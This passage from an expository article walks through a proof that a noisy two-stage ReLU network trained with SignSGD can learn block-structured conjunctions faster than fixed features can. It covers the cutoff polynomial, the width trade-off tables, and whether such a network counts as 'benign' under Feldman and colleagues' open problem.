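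The literals that contradict ψ, such as "not bit 1" and "bit 3" in the example, are inactive whenever ψ is true, so they all remain in Z. When the process stops, every batch example that satisfies ψ has at most r active literals in Z.

The same has to hold for nearly all new inputs. Let ε₀ be a small error allowance, slightly less than a constant times ε. Call a set of at most s batch examples bad if a new input satisfies ψ and has more than r active literals in the corresponding Z with probability above ε₀/m. The examples outside the set are independent of it, so the chance that none of them reveals the problem is at most (1 − ε₀/m)^(B − s). There are at most (s + 1)B^s sets to consider for each of the m blocks. The chance that the process ends with a bad set on any block is therefore at most

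m(s + 1) · B^s · e^(−ε₀(B − s)/m).

This is tiny when B is of order (m/ε)⁴. The bound does not depend on the distribution D, just as in the proof that conjunctions are learnable from few examples.

The algorithm creates units for random small subsets of the batch rather than making this selection. The hidden layer is so wide that it almost certainly contains many units for the right subsets.

### A cutoff times a polynomial

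In the four-bit example, one counter computed the conjunction because Z contained only the two literals that contradict it. Z usually contains other literals as well. With r = 2, the selection could begin with 1100 and would then stop, because 1001 differs from it in only two bits. In that case, |x|_Z is the number of bits on which x differs from 1100. The input 0100 violates the conjunction and has a count of 1, while 1001 satisfies it and has a count of 2, so no threshold on the count labels both correctly.

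The network therefore also has to approximate the polynomial Q from the previous section, which equals 1 if no contradicting literal is active and is close to 0 if between 1 and r of them are. For r = 2, one such polynomial is (2(3 − 2v)² − 1)/17, where v is the number of active contradicting literals. It equals 1 at v = 0 and 1/17 at v = 1 and v = 2. Beyond the cutoff Q can be very large, so the function to approximate is

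f(x) = Q(x) if |x|_Z ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

Every contradicting literal is in Z, so when |x|_Z ≤ r, at most r of them are active and Q is accurate. The function f therefore differs from ψ by more than a small amount only where ψ is true but |x|_Z > r, and the choice of Z makes such inputs rare.

Q comes from the initial random weights, which have seemed negligible until now. Barzilai proves that every polynomial of the required degree on a block is an average of random ReLU features max(0, ⟨w, x̄⟩), each multiplied by a suitable coefficient α(w). The coefficients average to zero, but individual ones can be very large. The ReLU features are fixed features of the usual kind, and the learned counters switch them off when the count exceeds r.

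To see how, write q for the count and ζ for the small contribution ⟨w, x̄⟩ of the initial weights, which is between −1/16 and 1/16 for the units that the proof uses. Combine units whose value of b + m² + 1 is close to a whole number j with units for which it is close to j − 1/2:

Σ [ max(0, j − q + ζ) − max(0, j − 1/2 − q + ζ) ] = (1/2) · max(0, r − q) + max(0, ζ) · 1[q ≤ r],

where j runs from 0 to r, and 1[q ≤ r] is 1 if q ≤ r and 0 otherwise. Each term on the left is 0 if j is below q, max(0, ζ) if j = q, and 1/2 if j is above q. For r = 2 the sums are as follows.

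| Count q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for ζ = 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sum for ζ = −0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Subtracting the second row from the first removes the part that depends only on the count, leaving the random feature max(0, ζ) for counts up to 2 and 0 for larger counts. In the full proof, the coefficients α(w) remove that part because they average to zero. The average over all the initial weights is then Q(x) for counts up to r and 0 for larger counts, which equals f(x).

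### The output layer and the total cost

Let f₁, …, f_m be these functions for the m blocks. The combination

−1 + 2( f₁(x) + … + f_m(x) )

is close to −1 if no conjunction is true, and about 1 or more if at least one is, except on a small fraction of inputs. Its sign is therefore usually the correct label. Some setting of the output weights comes close to this combination, and since it spreads the weight over a huge number of units, the vector of output weights has length at most √2.

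With the hidden layer fixed, the logistic loss is a convex function of the output weights, so SGD cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. A standard bound for SGD on convex problems shows that the expected loss after T steps is at most (3/4) · ε · log 2. The loss on a misclassified example is at least log 2, so the expected error is at most 3ε/4.

The cutoff r determines how wide the network must be. Covering the sets U takes a width of about B^(m²/r), because each set can have up to about 2m²/r examples. The polynomial has degree about √r, and producing it takes a width exponential in that degree. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, these two requirements contribute m²/r and √r to log J. The table shows both contributions for m = 1,000.

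| Cutoff r | Choosing examples, m²/r | Polynomial, √r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,032 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 316 | 326 |

This is the same trade-off as in the 2025 conjunction learner with k = m², so the best cutoff is again r = k^(2/3) = m^(4/3), and each contribution is then m^(2/3). The number of weights and the number of steps are both about J, so the training time is roughly J² up to polynomial factors, and squaring J only doubles the exponent.

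### Is this a natural network?

Whether the theorem settles the open problem depends on how one reads the problem. Feldman and colleagues ask in their abstract about "(S)GD on a (benign) neural network". Barzilai takes the question to cover any natural network and gradient-based algorithm, and on that reading the answer is no. Zhang and colleagues restate a narrower version, which specifies a fully connected ReLU network trained by SGD with a step size.

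Barzilai argues that the method is natural because its parts are familiar. The optimizer, SignSGD, uses only the signs of the gradient, and Bernstein and coauthors described it in 2018. Many theoretical papers on feature learning also use two-stage training with a single gradient step on the hidden layer, and several add noise during training. One can add that the loss and activation function are standard, and that the initial weights contain no stored program, unlike those of the networks that simulate Gaussian elimination.

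The separate blocks are the clearest departure from the narrower wording, and the proof depends on them. If every hidden unit received all m³ bits, choosing examples would contribute about m³/r to the exponent instead of m²/r. The best cutoff would then be r = m², giving an exponent of about m, and the training-time bound would be no better than the lower bound on fixed features. The design is defensible because the definition of the class fixes the blocks, Patel's learner also uses them, and the open problem lets the designer choose the network's size to suit the class. But choosing which inputs a unit can receive gives the network more information about the class than choosing its size does.

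The sign step is also sensitive to noise. For the units that become counters, each derivative is at most s/(B√(mJ)) in size, which is tiny, and the derivatives for the literals in Z must be exactly zero. Ordinary computer arithmetic preserves exact zeros, but any random error added to the gradient, however small, would turn them into steps of +1 or −1 and spoil the count. The first stage therefore falls outside the approximate-gradient model used in most lower bounds for training. It partly resembles the contrived networks of Abbe and colleagues, which used precise gradients to extract individual examples from a batch, but here chance picks out the examples, without a program.

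The tangent-kernel theorem of Malach and colleagues does not rule out this result, because it assumes zero initial output and approximate gradients. This network's initial outputs are of order m², barring an unlikely cancellation, and the sign step magnifies arbitrarily small derivatives.

The labels matter little in the first stage. The counters in the proof are units that come from examples labelled +1, and the noise keeps them inactive on all other examples. If the algorithm treated every label in the batch as +1, these counters would be the same and the proof would still work. Unlabelled inputs are therefore enough for the hidden layer to learn everything the proof needs. This fits the earlier observation that, for small but nonzero error, about 2^(m^(2/3)) features are enough for a designer who knows the input distribution. The network's advantage comes from adapting its features to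 the inputs.

The width is enormous even for tiny problems. The proof requires C₀ to be at least 960. For m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the inputs have 8 bits, so there are only 256 possible inputs, and 256 fixed features can represent every target. Yet the batch has at least 150 million examples, and J has more than five billion digits. In the four-bit example, the noise that activates the unit is about 4,200 standard deviations from zero, a value no practical random number generator would produce. Even if the constant in the lower bound on the number of features were 1, the proven bound on training time would fall below that lower bound only for m above roughly 10⁴⁰.

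The proof isn't optimized for small constants, so a more careful analysis could reduce these figures. They don't undermine the theorem, because the open problem is about growth rates. But because of them, little can be inferred from the result about networks of realistic size, and the paper contains no experiments.

Barzilai asks whether ordinary SGD without injected noise can achieve a comparable separation, and for which function classes such separations exist. The noise would be hard to remove from this proof. Without it, a unit with a bias near −m² and tiny weights is inactive on every example, so its derivatives are all zero and the first step leaves it unchanged. Nearly all units with a positive bias are active on every example in the batch, so their activity doesn't distinguish a few examples from the rest. A version for plain SGD would need another source of variety among the units,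 such as larger initial weights or many small steps on different examples, and would also have to replace the sign step. As of early December 2026, Feldman and colleagues do not appear to have stated publicly whether they regard this network as benign.
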